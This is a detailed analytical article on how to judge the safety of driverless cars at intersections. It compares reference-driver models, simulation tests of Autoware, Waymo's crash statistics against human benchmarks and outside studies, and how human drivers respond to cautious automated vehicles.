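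No company can show by driving before launch that its fleet meets the target death rate. Even with no deaths, a fleet would need about 30 million hours on the road to show this with 95% confidence. The roughly 8,000 robotaxis operating in China and the United States at the end of 2025 would take about eight months to reach that total if each ran 16 hours a day. A new company with 100 cars would take about 50 years at the same rate, and each major software update would make the earlier hours weaker evidence about the current car.

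A low overall risk can also hide a dangerous manoeuvre. An automated taxi that spends 1% of its time turning left could be ten times as deadly as the target during those turns and still meet the target overall if it was 10% better the rest of the time. The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Ten Times Safer* proposes requiring a tenfold improvement overall and forbidding worse-than-human performance in any single operating domain. It calls the competent and careful driver too low a bar and cites the more than 40,000 people who died on US roads in 2023. That figure covers crashes involving all drivers, including drunk and reckless ones, so it is a better argument against using the average driver as the standard. The ban on worse-than-human performance in any domain is a good idea, and it should also apply to individual manoeuvres.

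The distribution of deaths matters as well as the total. Koopman and Widen list criteria that a good average does not by itself satisfy, including that automated vehicles should not shift risk onto vulnerable people and should not drive negligently. A car that protected its passengers better but hit more pedestrians could meet a standard based on total deaths while violating both criteria.

Waymo's safety case, described in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), combines approaches. Its acceptance criteria vary with the potential severity of a crash, the car's role in the conflict and the level of aggregation, among other things. Such a case can include a reference driver for single conflicts and crash rates for the whole fleet. This seems right, because each covers a gap in the other.

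### Two reference drivers at an intersection

The best-known official reference driver is in UN Regulation No. 157, the 2021 rules for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The regulation requires these systems to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions, and the driver model helps to decide which collisions are preventable. When another car cuts in, the model driver perceives a risk once that car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 s to evaluate the risk, and another 0.75 s passes before the car begins to slow. Braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s².

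Waymo's reference driver, NIEON, is always attentive and responds according to Engström and colleagues' formula.

Suppose the roles in the example are reversed, so that the driverless car is going straight on at 50 km/h and a human driver turns left across its lane. The turning car moves off as in the example, but its driver then sees a pedestrian and stops across the lane. To judge whether the driverless car should have avoided the resulting crash, an assessor considers what each reference driver would have done in its place.

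Waymo's model applies directly to this conflict. As before, the turning car can stop gently until 2.3 s and enters the lane at 3.0 s. Regulation No. 157 has no equivalent of a lane centre for a car waiting to turn, so the assessor has to choose when the driver perceives the risk. The table uses the same braking for both models, so only the timing differs. The last row shows a driverless car that has the EU's braking figures but does not react until the other car is in its lane.

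| Who responds, and to what | Starts braking | Distance needed at the start | Impact speed if 60 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 157 driver, first 0.375 m of movement | 1.8 s | 41 m | No impact |
| Waymo's driver | 3.3 s | 62 m | 21 km/h |
| No. 157 driver, car can no longer stop gently | 3.5 s | 65 m | 31 km/h |
| No. 157 driver, car enters the lane | 4.2 s | 74 m | 49 km/h |
| Driverless car, car enters the lane | 3.1 s | 61 m | 14 km/h |

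The two human models differ by only 3 m when they use the same trigger, but changing the trigger for the Regulation No. 157 driver shifts the result by 33 m. Under the strictest trigger, the driver brakes for every car that creeps forward. Under the most lenient, the driver sees a car turning in front of them but does not brake until it is in their path. A safety case that cites this model at an intersection should therefore state the trigger as prominently as the reaction time.

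In the last row, the driverless car does less well than its braking figures suggest. It reacts in a tenth of a second but barely outperforms an attentive human, because the human started responding to the other car's approach before that car reached the lane.

Neither model can be used to decide when the driverless car should itself turn left, because both describe how a driver responds to a conflict that has already begun. Much of careful driving is not creating conflicts in the first place, and for that part a manufacturer needs a gap rule or evidence about which gaps in traffic careful drivers reject.

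### A driver who never looks away

Waymo's reference driver never stops paying attention to the road. Critics can object that no such person exists, and that comparing a car with an imaginary driver proves little about real safety.

The usual reply is that a standard need not describe a real driver. The careful driver in British law is imaginary too, and courts still use it. Leaving inattention out of the driver model also makes the comparison harder for the company, since a model that included distracted driving would crash more often and be easier to beat. Nobody is always attentive, but most drivers are attentive most of the time, so researchers can measure how attentive drivers respond, as Engström and colleagues did.

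Waymo reported in 2022 that its reference driver would have avoided 62.5% of a set of fatal crashes reconstructed in simulation, and its automated system 75%. This supports the claim that the reference driver is better than many human drivers, though a sample of fatal crashes is bound to contain unusually bad driving. The Department for Transport says only that such an ideal driver may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions".

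The reply is convincing on inattention but weaker on anticipation, because the formula, unlike Waymo's newer model, cannot represent a driver who eases off early. An assessor should also ask how often each vehicle gets into conflicts, since a car could handle every conflict better than the reference driver and still get into twice as many.

### Autoware's left turns

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Autoware, open-source level 4 driving software that is popular in research. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. The method doesn't examine the software's internal workings and has two stages. One resembles a driving licence test, with set scenarios for separate skills. The other estimates the software's crash rate in simulated traffic. Liu,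 Wang and colleagues argue that set scenarios cannot be enough, because much of the software is learned and may fail unpredictably, even in ordinary situations.

The licence test covers 14 skills. For the unprotected left turn, the researchers varied the distance and speed of an oncoming car. For each case, they worked out how hard the turning car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision, and compared that with what human drivers do in recorded traffic. They left out cases that were trivial or physically impossible and sampled the hard ones more densely. They ran each of the resulting 91 cases three times in a simulated copy of the university's test track, and a single collision in any run meant failure.

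The results for seven of the skills are in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*:

| Skill | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 7 |
| Go straight while an oncoming car turns left | 297 | 165 |
| Turn right | 111 | 36 |
| Go straight while another car turns right | 216 | 6 |
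| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 99 | 78 |
| Respond to a pedestrian on a crosswalk | 150 | 0 |
| Respond to a light turning yellow | 120 | 0 |

Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It failed the left turn, with collisions in 7 of 273 runs (2.6%). Liu and colleagues compared the smallest time to collision in each run with the smallest a driver would have had by braking at once and stopping 4 m short. They found that 245 of the 266 runs without a collision (92%) were "ultra-conservative". But a combined rating, which takes the least cautious of several measures, classed 66% of all runs as ultra-conservative and 10% as aggressive in the period before the two paths crossed.

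The software was cautious in some situations and dangerous in others. When it was more than 1.64 s from the conflict point as the oncoming car entered the intersection, it always let that car pass and then waited at least 4.2 s before entering the conflict point. In all seven collisions, it was closer than that, between 1.4 and 4.3 m from the conflict point. It braked immediately each time, but at an average of only 1.9 to 2.7 m/s². Braking at 5 m/s² from its turning speed of 13 km/h would have stopped it in about 1.3 m, plus a short distance while the brakes built up force, so harder braking would probably have prevented most of these collisions. It braked almost as gently when cars cut in front of it, whether the required deceleration was 0.1 or 4.9 m/s².

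An average rating for caution is therefore weak evidence of safety. A company could truthfully write in a safety case that its vehicle was ultra-conservative in 92% of left turns without a collision, even if the vehicle had a braking fault. A safety case needs separate evidence that the car waits for long gaps and that it can stop in an emergency.

Repeating the runs also mattered. The seven collisions came from five of the 91 cases, and none of the five ended in a collision all three times. Running each case once would have found two or three of the five on average. The 2.6% figure is not a crash rate for left turns in traffic, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

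A pass is also weaker evidence than it seems. Autoware completed 150 runs with a pedestrian on a crosswalk without a collision, but even if all the runs were independent, a system with a true failure rate of 2% would do this about one time in twenty. An examiner can reasonably expect a person who stops for one pedestrian in a short driving test to stop for the next, but there is less reason to expect this of learned software.

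In the simulated traffic, the software drove about 3,500 laps of a route with signals, roundabouts and an unprotected left turn. Crashes are so rare that ordinary traffic would have taken far too long to produce enough of them, so the researchers made other drivers' dangerous manoeuvres more common and then corrected for it:

estimated crash rate = average of (crash × p/q)

Here "crash" is 1 if a run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p is how likely the other drivers' behaviour is in normal traffic, and q is how likely it was in the test. If a manoeuvre was 1,000 times as common in the test as in normal traffic, a crash that followed it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

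By this method, Autoware crashes about once every 330 miles (530 km), roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulated human drivers crashed at almost the real rate for the area, which is good evidence that the simulated traffic was realistic but does not confirm that people would behave the same way around an automated vehicle. The researchers gave the software the exact positions of everything around it, so the test could not expose perception errors. Autoware is a research system, so its crash rate does not indicate Waymo's.

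The traffic test also revealed faults that the set scenarios had missed. In one left turn on a green light, Autoware stopped and blocked the lane because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. Its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, although Autoware had passed every traffic-light case in the licence test. Those cases tested whether Autoware obeyed signals but not whether it predicted that other drivers would.

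Liu and colleagues ran the software in a real car on the test track, with virtual traffic. The car was going straight on at a green light when a virtual driver ran a red light. The real car slowed down, but not enough, and hit the virtual one.

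## Crash records at intersections

Liu and colleagues estimated Autoware's crash rate in simulated traffic. For a fleet that already carries passengers, real crashes are better evidence, and Waymo publishes enough data about its crashes for others to check them. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) on public roads with nobody at the wheel. About 89% of those miles were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta.

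### Building a human benchmark

Comparing the fleet's crash record with that of human drivers requires the number of crashes and miles driven for each group. Dividing human crashes by human miles gives the benchmark crash rate. Multiplying that rate by the fleet's mileage gives the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

To be comparable with an automated fleet's record, the human crash rate has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the fleet's record includes every crash that one of its cars is in. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first number would make the human crash rate look over 40% lower than it is.

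Automated vehicle companies and human drivers also report different crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles, and until June 2025 this included any contact that caused damage, however slight. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000. NHTSA now uses a $1,000 threshold too, but companies must still report crashes below it if their vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved. No database of human drivers' crashes has such a rule, so Waymo (2025) dropped its comparison of all damage crashes. It focuses on crashes that injured someone or deployed an airbag, regardless of fault.

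Waymo's crash comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. The comparison therefore misses cases where a Waymo or a human driver makes two other drivers swerve into each other but is not hit.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo corrects the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for this, which raises it by about 47%. It leaves the airbag crash rate uncorrected because nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported.

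Human and automated crash rates also have to be compared on similar roads. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix but 6.71 in San Francisco. For its benchmark, Waymo uses human crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then divides the map into small cells and gives more weight to those where its cars drive most. It cannot match the time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages.

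The last step is to allow for chance. Rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, so if a fleet has had 15 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for its true average over the distance it drove is about 8 to 25. If human drivers would have had 404 crashes over the same distance, even 25 is 94% fewer.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

The intervals in this table treat the human figure as exact, which matters little because it rests on billions of miles.

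| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Injury, rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |
| Airbag, between vehicles at intersections | 241 | 12 | 95% (91–97%) |
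| Airbag, rear-end | 57 | 34 | 41% (17–59%) |

By this estimate, Waymo's cars avoided 841 injury crashes, almost half of them at intersections. Intersection crashes make up 8% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with an estimated 39% for human drivers over the same distance.

The rows are types of crash, so the first row does not include every crash at an intersection. If a driver hits a Waymo from behind while it waits at a red light, the crash counts as rear-end. If a turning Waymo hits somebody on a crosswalk, it counts as a pedestrian crash. Waymo does not publish how many of the seven pedestrian and nine cyclist crashes happened at intersections.

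Rear-end crashes are now nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In Atlanta in September 2026, for example, a passenger reported a moderate injury after a driver ran into a Waymo waiting at a red light, according to a federal report reproduced by The Machine Record. These counts do not show whether the cars' caution also contributes to such crashes.

The correction for unreported crashes matters much more for rear-end crashes than for intersection crashes. Without it, the human figure for intersections falls from 404 to about 275, and Waymo's reduction is still 95%. For rear-end crashes, the human figure falls from 169 to about 115, and the reduction shrinks from 48% to 23%. The airbag figures, which have no such correction, show a 41% reduction, so some improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain.

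Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) also found that crashes between vehicles at intersections had the largest reduction, 96% for those with injuries. The later total includes those miles, so it does not independently confirm the result, but it does show that the advantage lasted while the fleet's mileage grew almost fivefold and the service expanded.

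### An outside count of police-reportable crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, dealt with underreporting differently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of their crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

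Of the 736 crashes on public roads, 159 were judged reportable or possibly reportable. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) |
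|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Waymo hit a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Side impacts and angled collisions are the nearest match to Waymo's intersection category, and the reduction for them is 61%, not 96%. Teoh and colleagues include crashes that only damaged the vehicles, so both figures could be right if Waymo's cars avoid most serious collisions but a smaller share of minor ones. The cyclist row is based on three crashes, so the true rate could be well below the human rate or far above it. Waymo's later figures, with nine injury crashes against 65, are better evidence on cyclists.

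The choice of human benchmark explains some of the remaining difference. In San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 35% in all police-reportable crashes and 76% in injury crashes, while Waymo reports 90% for injury crashes. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo drove mostly in the dense city itself, where human drivers crash more often. According to Waymo, California police records also miss many crashes that cause only property damage, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The 35% figure is therefore probably too low.

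Waymo's benchmark needs the same scrutiny, because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the human-driver injury crashes expected in the benchmark. If the true human injury-crash rate there were half of Waymo's figure, the fleet's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 76%.

The IIHS judgements were subjective, but they seem to have erred against Waymo. Even among the crashes from all companies that the researchers called clearly reportable, the federal records mention police involvement in only 68%. The study adds an outside judgement about which crashes to count, but it is not fully independent of Waymo. It uses the company's mileage and crash descriptions, and Teoh and Kidd have written guidance with Waymo staff on such comparisons.

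### The mix of crashes across companies

Comparisons of crashes per mile leave out companies that do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing shares of crashes. For example, if left turns across traffic caused 10% of human drivers' crashes but 4% of crashes involving automated vehicles, the ratio would be 0.4. Calculating this ratio does not require mileage, but the ratio cannot show which group crashes more often.

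Jang assembled 2,450 reported crashes from 2021 to 2026. For the comparison he used the 828 that happened by 2024, the last year with data from NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. Between 456 and 576 of the 828 involved driverless vehicles, depending on whether cars recorded as having a remote operator count as driverless. Cruise recorded its driverless cars that way, and Waymo did not.

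Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, classified each crash by type from the company's description. Jang then repeated the analysis with several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted only differences that appeared under all of them. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across the other's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

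Multiplying the first range by the overall IIHS ratio of 0.32 suggests that driverless vehicles have 85 to 93% fewer turn-across-path crashes per mile. This estimate is rough because Jang included several companies and used a national human sample. It also combines crashes in which the automated vehicle was turning left with crashes in which it was going straight while another vehicle turned, so a low crash rate does not prove that the automated vehicle chooses gaps well.

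In rear-end crashes between human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is exactly 1. For driverless vehicles, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05–0.23), or about 12 crashes as the striking vehicle for every 100 as the struck one. Without Waymo the ratio was 0.143, but the interval widened to 0–0.45. Driverless vehicles were also more often stationary when a crash happened. In collisions between vehicles on crossing roads, the driverless vehicle was stationary in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles.

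The rear-end ratio assumes that a vehicle's chance of being struck depends only on how much it drives. If a vehicle's sudden braking leads other drivers to hit it more often, the ratio falls even if the vehicle strikes others just as often. Jang found no sign of this, because driverless vehicles were stationary in rear-end crashes no more often than human-driven ones. But this is a weak test, since a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when it is hit.

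The language model is another weak point. It chose the right crash type in 74% of the cases that Jang could check against the form's structured fields, but those fields cannot identify turns across a path, so he could not check the model on those crashes this way. The model would have had to miss more than half of them to produce the result by mistake. Jang also counted every collision with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. These collisions made up a smaller share of automated-vehicle crashes than of human crashes in the main comparisons, but a larger share once he reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated vehicles drive. The turning result is therefore likely but less certain than the published range suggests.

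Companies write the descriptions themselves, and this affected the model. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle struck the other one, but the model classified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end ratio. A person who relies on the descriptions alone also risks adopting the company's account of who hit whom.

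An earlier study that Jang cites, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), conflicts with his result. It matched crashes by conditions and found that automated vehicles crashed less often in most situations but 1.98 times as often when turning. Its data mixed automated vehicles with cars that only assist a driver, so Jang's analysis is more relevant to a driverless car, although he did not reconcile the two results case by case.

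### Mileage, empty cars and easy roads

Waymo supplies the mileage used to calculate its own crash rates, and overstating it would lower every rate. The mileage would have to be about 27 times too high to explain the intersection result, but doubling it would be enough to explain the result for rear-end crashes with injuries. Waymo also reports some of its mileage to the California Public Utilities Commission, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) took the driverless miles of both Waymo and Cruise from such reports.

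Crashes missing from the records would be a more serious problem, and Cruise's false report of October 2023 showed that a company can leave out the worst part of a crash. Companies have a legal duty to report, and the other people in a crash can complain to the police or an insurer. Insurance claims offer a partial check because the injured party makes them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo that found nine claims for property damage and two for injury over 25.3 million miles, 88% and 92% below the rates for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars on the road explains little of Waymo's advantage.

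Crash severity is hard to compare between automated and human-driven cars because an automated car can be empty, while a human-driven car always has somebody in it. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos had no occupants. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people on board. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes.

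Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag figures support this for intersections, with 12 crashes against 241 for human drivers. Jang's data also allow a rough correction for empty cars. Occupied vehicles had an injury in 44% of crashes, compared with 28% for driverless vehicles overall, so filling every car might raise the number of injury crashes by about half. At intersections that would mean about 23 crashes instead of 15, still 94% below the human figure. For rear-end crashes it would mean about 137, against 169 for human drivers, which removes most of the reduction.

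Waymo's cars may also have driven on easier roads. Almost half of their crashes in the IIHS sample happened where the speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h) or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and none of the five areas gets much snow. However, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, and the location weighting removes much of the difference between neighbourhoods.

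That weighting cannot account for route choice within a neighbourhood. Nobody publishes how many unprotected left turns Waymo's cars make, so its crash rate per mile is a poor guide to its risk per turn. If the cars made only a third as many risky crossings as human drivers, and all the human crashes happened at such crossings, the fair comparison would be 15 Waymo crashes against about 135 for human drivers, which is still an 89% reduction. Avoiding difficult turns is a legitimate way to be safe, but a safety case for the turn itself needs data on how many turns the cars make.

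### Too few miles to compare deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful result. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in one fatal crash about every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over the distance Waymo has driven, so the difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo had been in one or none.

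The nearest available measure to deaths alone combines deaths with serious injuries. By Waymo's count, its cars had three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. This count depends on police reports, and Waymo lists a crash as unknown if it cannot obtain the report in time. A large reduction in serious injuries makes a large reduction in deaths likely, but deaths could follow a different pattern, for example if most were caused by speeding drivers hitting stationary Waymos.

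### One company's record

Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies do not voluntarily report their driverless mileage and no federal rule requires them to. The institute wants NHTSA to collect mileage by month and place, and says the present system could not monitor a large expansion.

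Waymo's results do not apply to its competitors. Chen and Shladover found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco, when each company had driven about a million miles or less. Autoware's simulated crash rate was about 1,000 times the human rate. The lack of a rate for Tesla or Zoox does not show that either is dangerous, but Waymo's record cannot be used to show that they are safe.

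According to Jang's pricing paper, even Waymo's record transfers imperfectly to a new city because nearly all of it comes from three urban areas. The record also mixes old software with new, since dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. This is less of a problem than it was, because the fleet drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. Early results in a new city can also mislead. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly above the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. By June 2026, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes there over 21 million miles.

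### When the automated vehicle was at fault

A crash rate does not measure how often the automated vehicle causes the crashes that occur. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of its 64 driverless crashes and may have been in another five. Cruise's car was the main contributor in six of its 41 and may have been in another three. Across all companies, including crashes with a safety driver on board, the automated vehicle was or may have been the main contributor in six of 45 side impacts and angled collisions. These judgements also rely on the companies' descriptions, and the study does not explain what went wrong in each case.

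Cruise's crashes in June 2022 and October 2023 remain the clearest examples of prediction failures around intersections. The 2025 and 2026 investigations involve different failures, and many of the events caused no collision, so they do not appear in crash rates.

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus with its stop arms out and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still extended, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including a passenger car following the Waymo, and nobody crashed. Because the remote assistant gave the wrong answer after the software had stopped the car, Waymo's safety case has to cover its remote staff and the questions the software sends them.

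KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that Austin's school district had already documented 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses by November 2025. NHTSA (2025) told the company in a letter of 3 December that it had opened an investigation, so regulators were already examining the problem when the January event happened. An outside expert told KQED that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of the cases. Even so, a stopped school bus is a foreseeable situation with a simple rule, and repeated failures are hard to excuse by pointing to a low crash rate.

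On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency number, which Cruise's staff had failed to do in 2023, and later directed the car to the kerb. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and NHTSA has opened its own investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. An expert told KQED that a faster car would have injured the child much more severely. Investigators also have to establish whether the car should have been going more slowly outside a school.

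Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin drew federal attention within days of its launch in June 2025. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reported that NHTSA was looking into cars that broke basic traffic laws. About a dozen cars were operating, each with a human observer in the front seat. Regulators could act immediately on video of a car breaking a traffic rule, but they could not have calculated a meaningful crash rate from so few cars with no published mileage.

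## Whether more caution makes mixed traffic safer

People often complain that automated vehicles are too careful for the traffic around them, partly because in rear-end crashes another driver usually runs into the automated vehicle. If the complaint is right, a driverless car that waits for an 8 s gap could make its own turn safer while making the street more dangerous.

Engineers tend to call cautious automated vehicles "conservative", which can mean three things. It can describe what the software assumes, for example that an oncoming driver will react slowly. Other drivers see only the resulting movement. It can also mean large margins, such as waiting for an 8 s gap where many people would take 6 s, which other drivers notice as a delay. People also use it for hesitant or abrupt movement, as when a car starts to turn and stops again, or brakes hard for something nobody else has seen.

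Caution and safety do not have to go together. In the Michigan tests, Autoware waited a long time after most oncoming cars had passed, yet braked too gently when it had misjudged one. Software that assumes a child may be standing behind a parked van can start slowing 50 m away, gently enough that the driver behind hardly notices.

### How caution could backfire

Drivers cannot watch everything, so they expect others to do what drivers usually do. An automated vehicle that waits longer than most people would can therefore avoid a risky turn and still be hit from behind by a driver who assumed it had gone.

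Caution makes streets more dangerous overall only if drivers rely on such habits, automated vehicles often depart from them, and the resulting crashes outweigh the ones that caution prevents.

Drivers clearly rely on habitual expectations of other road users. False assumptions about other people were among the most common driver errors in the intersection crashes Choi studied, and drivers respond later when events contradict what they expected. They may also be forming new habits around automated vehicles. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) summarises an analysis by Wang and colleagues of Waymo recordings at traffic lights. Human drivers stopped 1.73 m behind an automated vehicle, compared with 2.77 m behind a human-driven one, and moved off 0.49 s after it instead of 1.04 s. It is less clear whether people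 follow automated vehicles more closely in moving traffic. Of two other analyses of Waymo recordings in the same summary, one found shorter time gaps and the other found longer ones.

### Waymo and Lyft cars at all-way stops

The most direct evidence on whether automated vehicles break drivers' expectations at intersections comes from all-way stops, where drivers have to settle among themselves who goes first. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, searched recordings from Waymo's and Lyft's automated cars for pairs of vehicles whose paths crossed or merged at such intersections. They found about 2,600 encounters, about 970 of which involved an automated vehicle. Papers from 2021 describe both sets of recordings, so the driving is at least about five years old.

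The table gives averages for crossing paths. Required braking is the hardest braking the second vehicle would have needed to stop short of the conflict point, at any moment before the first vehicle had passed it.

| Order of crossing | Margin, Waymo data | Required braking, Waymo data | Margin, Lyft data | Required braking, Lyft data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 4.1 s | 0.53 m/s² | 4.7 s | 0.61 m/s² |
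| Human, then automated | 5.3 s | 0.39 m/s² | 7.4 s | 0.65 m/s² |
| Automated, then human | 3.8 s | 0.69 m/s² | 3.9 s | 0.88 m/s² |

Automated vehicles that went second left more room than human drivers did. In merging conflicts, they waited more than 5 s so often that the researchers raised their cut-off for an encounter from 5 to 10 s. Human drivers who went second left less room behind an automated vehicle than behind another human driver, and their required braking was 30 to 50% higher, in merging conflicts as well.

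Rahmani and colleagues suggest that these drivers could not tell whether the automated vehicle was yielding or going, so they hesitated and slowed down late. This is an inference, because the recordings do not show what anyone expected. The braking was also gentle, since even the highest average, 0.89 m/s², is less than a third of the braking that the EU gap rule allows a turning vehicle to cause for a driver with priority.

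Trust could explain these results just as well as confusion. A driver who trusts an automated vehicle to keep moving may roll towards the conflict point while the vehicle is still crossing, which shortens the margin and increases the required braking. Margins also varied less behind automated vehicles than behind human drivers, whereas confusion should make them vary more.

But the method could also have hidden some surprising movements. To remove noise, the researchers smoothed the speed records, keeping only changes that lasted about two seconds or longer. Half a second of sharp braking, the movement most likely to startle someone, would hardly show. The study also has no crash data, though it cites reports of earlier crashes in California, in which researchers had named unexpected behaviour by automated vehicles as a main factor.

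Lyft's and Waymo's cars behaved quite differently. Rahmani and colleagues calculated, moment by moment, which vehicle would reach the conflict point first if both held their speed. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had often been on course to arrive second, so either they pushed in or the Lyft car gave up its turn. This happened less with Waymo's cars, whose approach resembled that of human drivers. Lyft's cars also pulled away more slowly from a standstill. People took advantage of Lyft's cars the most, even though those cars left the largest margins in the table.

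### Taking the turn of a car that always yields

Game theory offers a reason for this. Suppose two cars reach an intersection together. Going first saves a driver a few seconds, worth T, but if the other car doesn't give way there is a crash, which costs C. If the driver thinks the other car will give way with probability q, going first is worthwhile when

q·T > (1 − q)·C, or q > C/(C + T)

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a few seconds' delay, a driver should push in only when more than 99.99% sure that the other car will yield. Few human drivers are that predictable, so most people wait. If a car always yields, going first is the better choice however bad a crash would be. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, credit this argument to Millard-Ball (2018), who predicted that other road users would widely exploit vehicles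 known to yield.

However, no vehicle can always yield, because none can stop in time when someone pulls out just in front of it. The argument gives clearer reason to expect lost turns and longer waits than crashes. Crashes would come mainly from drivers who overestimate how quickly an automated car can stop, or who mistake a human-driven car for an automated one.

Several experiments support the prediction about lost turns. Reddy and colleagues describe a Dutch field test by Soni and colleagues (2022) that used a human-driven car that looked automated. Drivers accepted smaller gaps when merging in front of it than in front of an ordinary car, and even smaller gaps after hearing good things about automated vehicles. In a simulator study by Trende and colleagues (2019), drivers at intersections accepted gaps more often in front of vehicles they could recognise as automated. The two kinds of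 vehicle drove alike, but the researchers had told the drivers that the automated ones would avoid collisions, so reputation alone seems to be enough to make drivers accept more gaps.

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of an automated car at a four-way intersection with yield signs. Fifty New York drivers encountered the car while wearing virtual-reality headsets. It matched their speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version always yielded, one never did, and one used a neural network to copy human drivers' decisions. The table shows how often the human went first.

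| Automated car's style | Human had priority | Automated car had priority |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 61 of 75 | 54 of 75 |
| Copies human drivers | 52 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Never yields | 4 of 74 | 3 of 71 |

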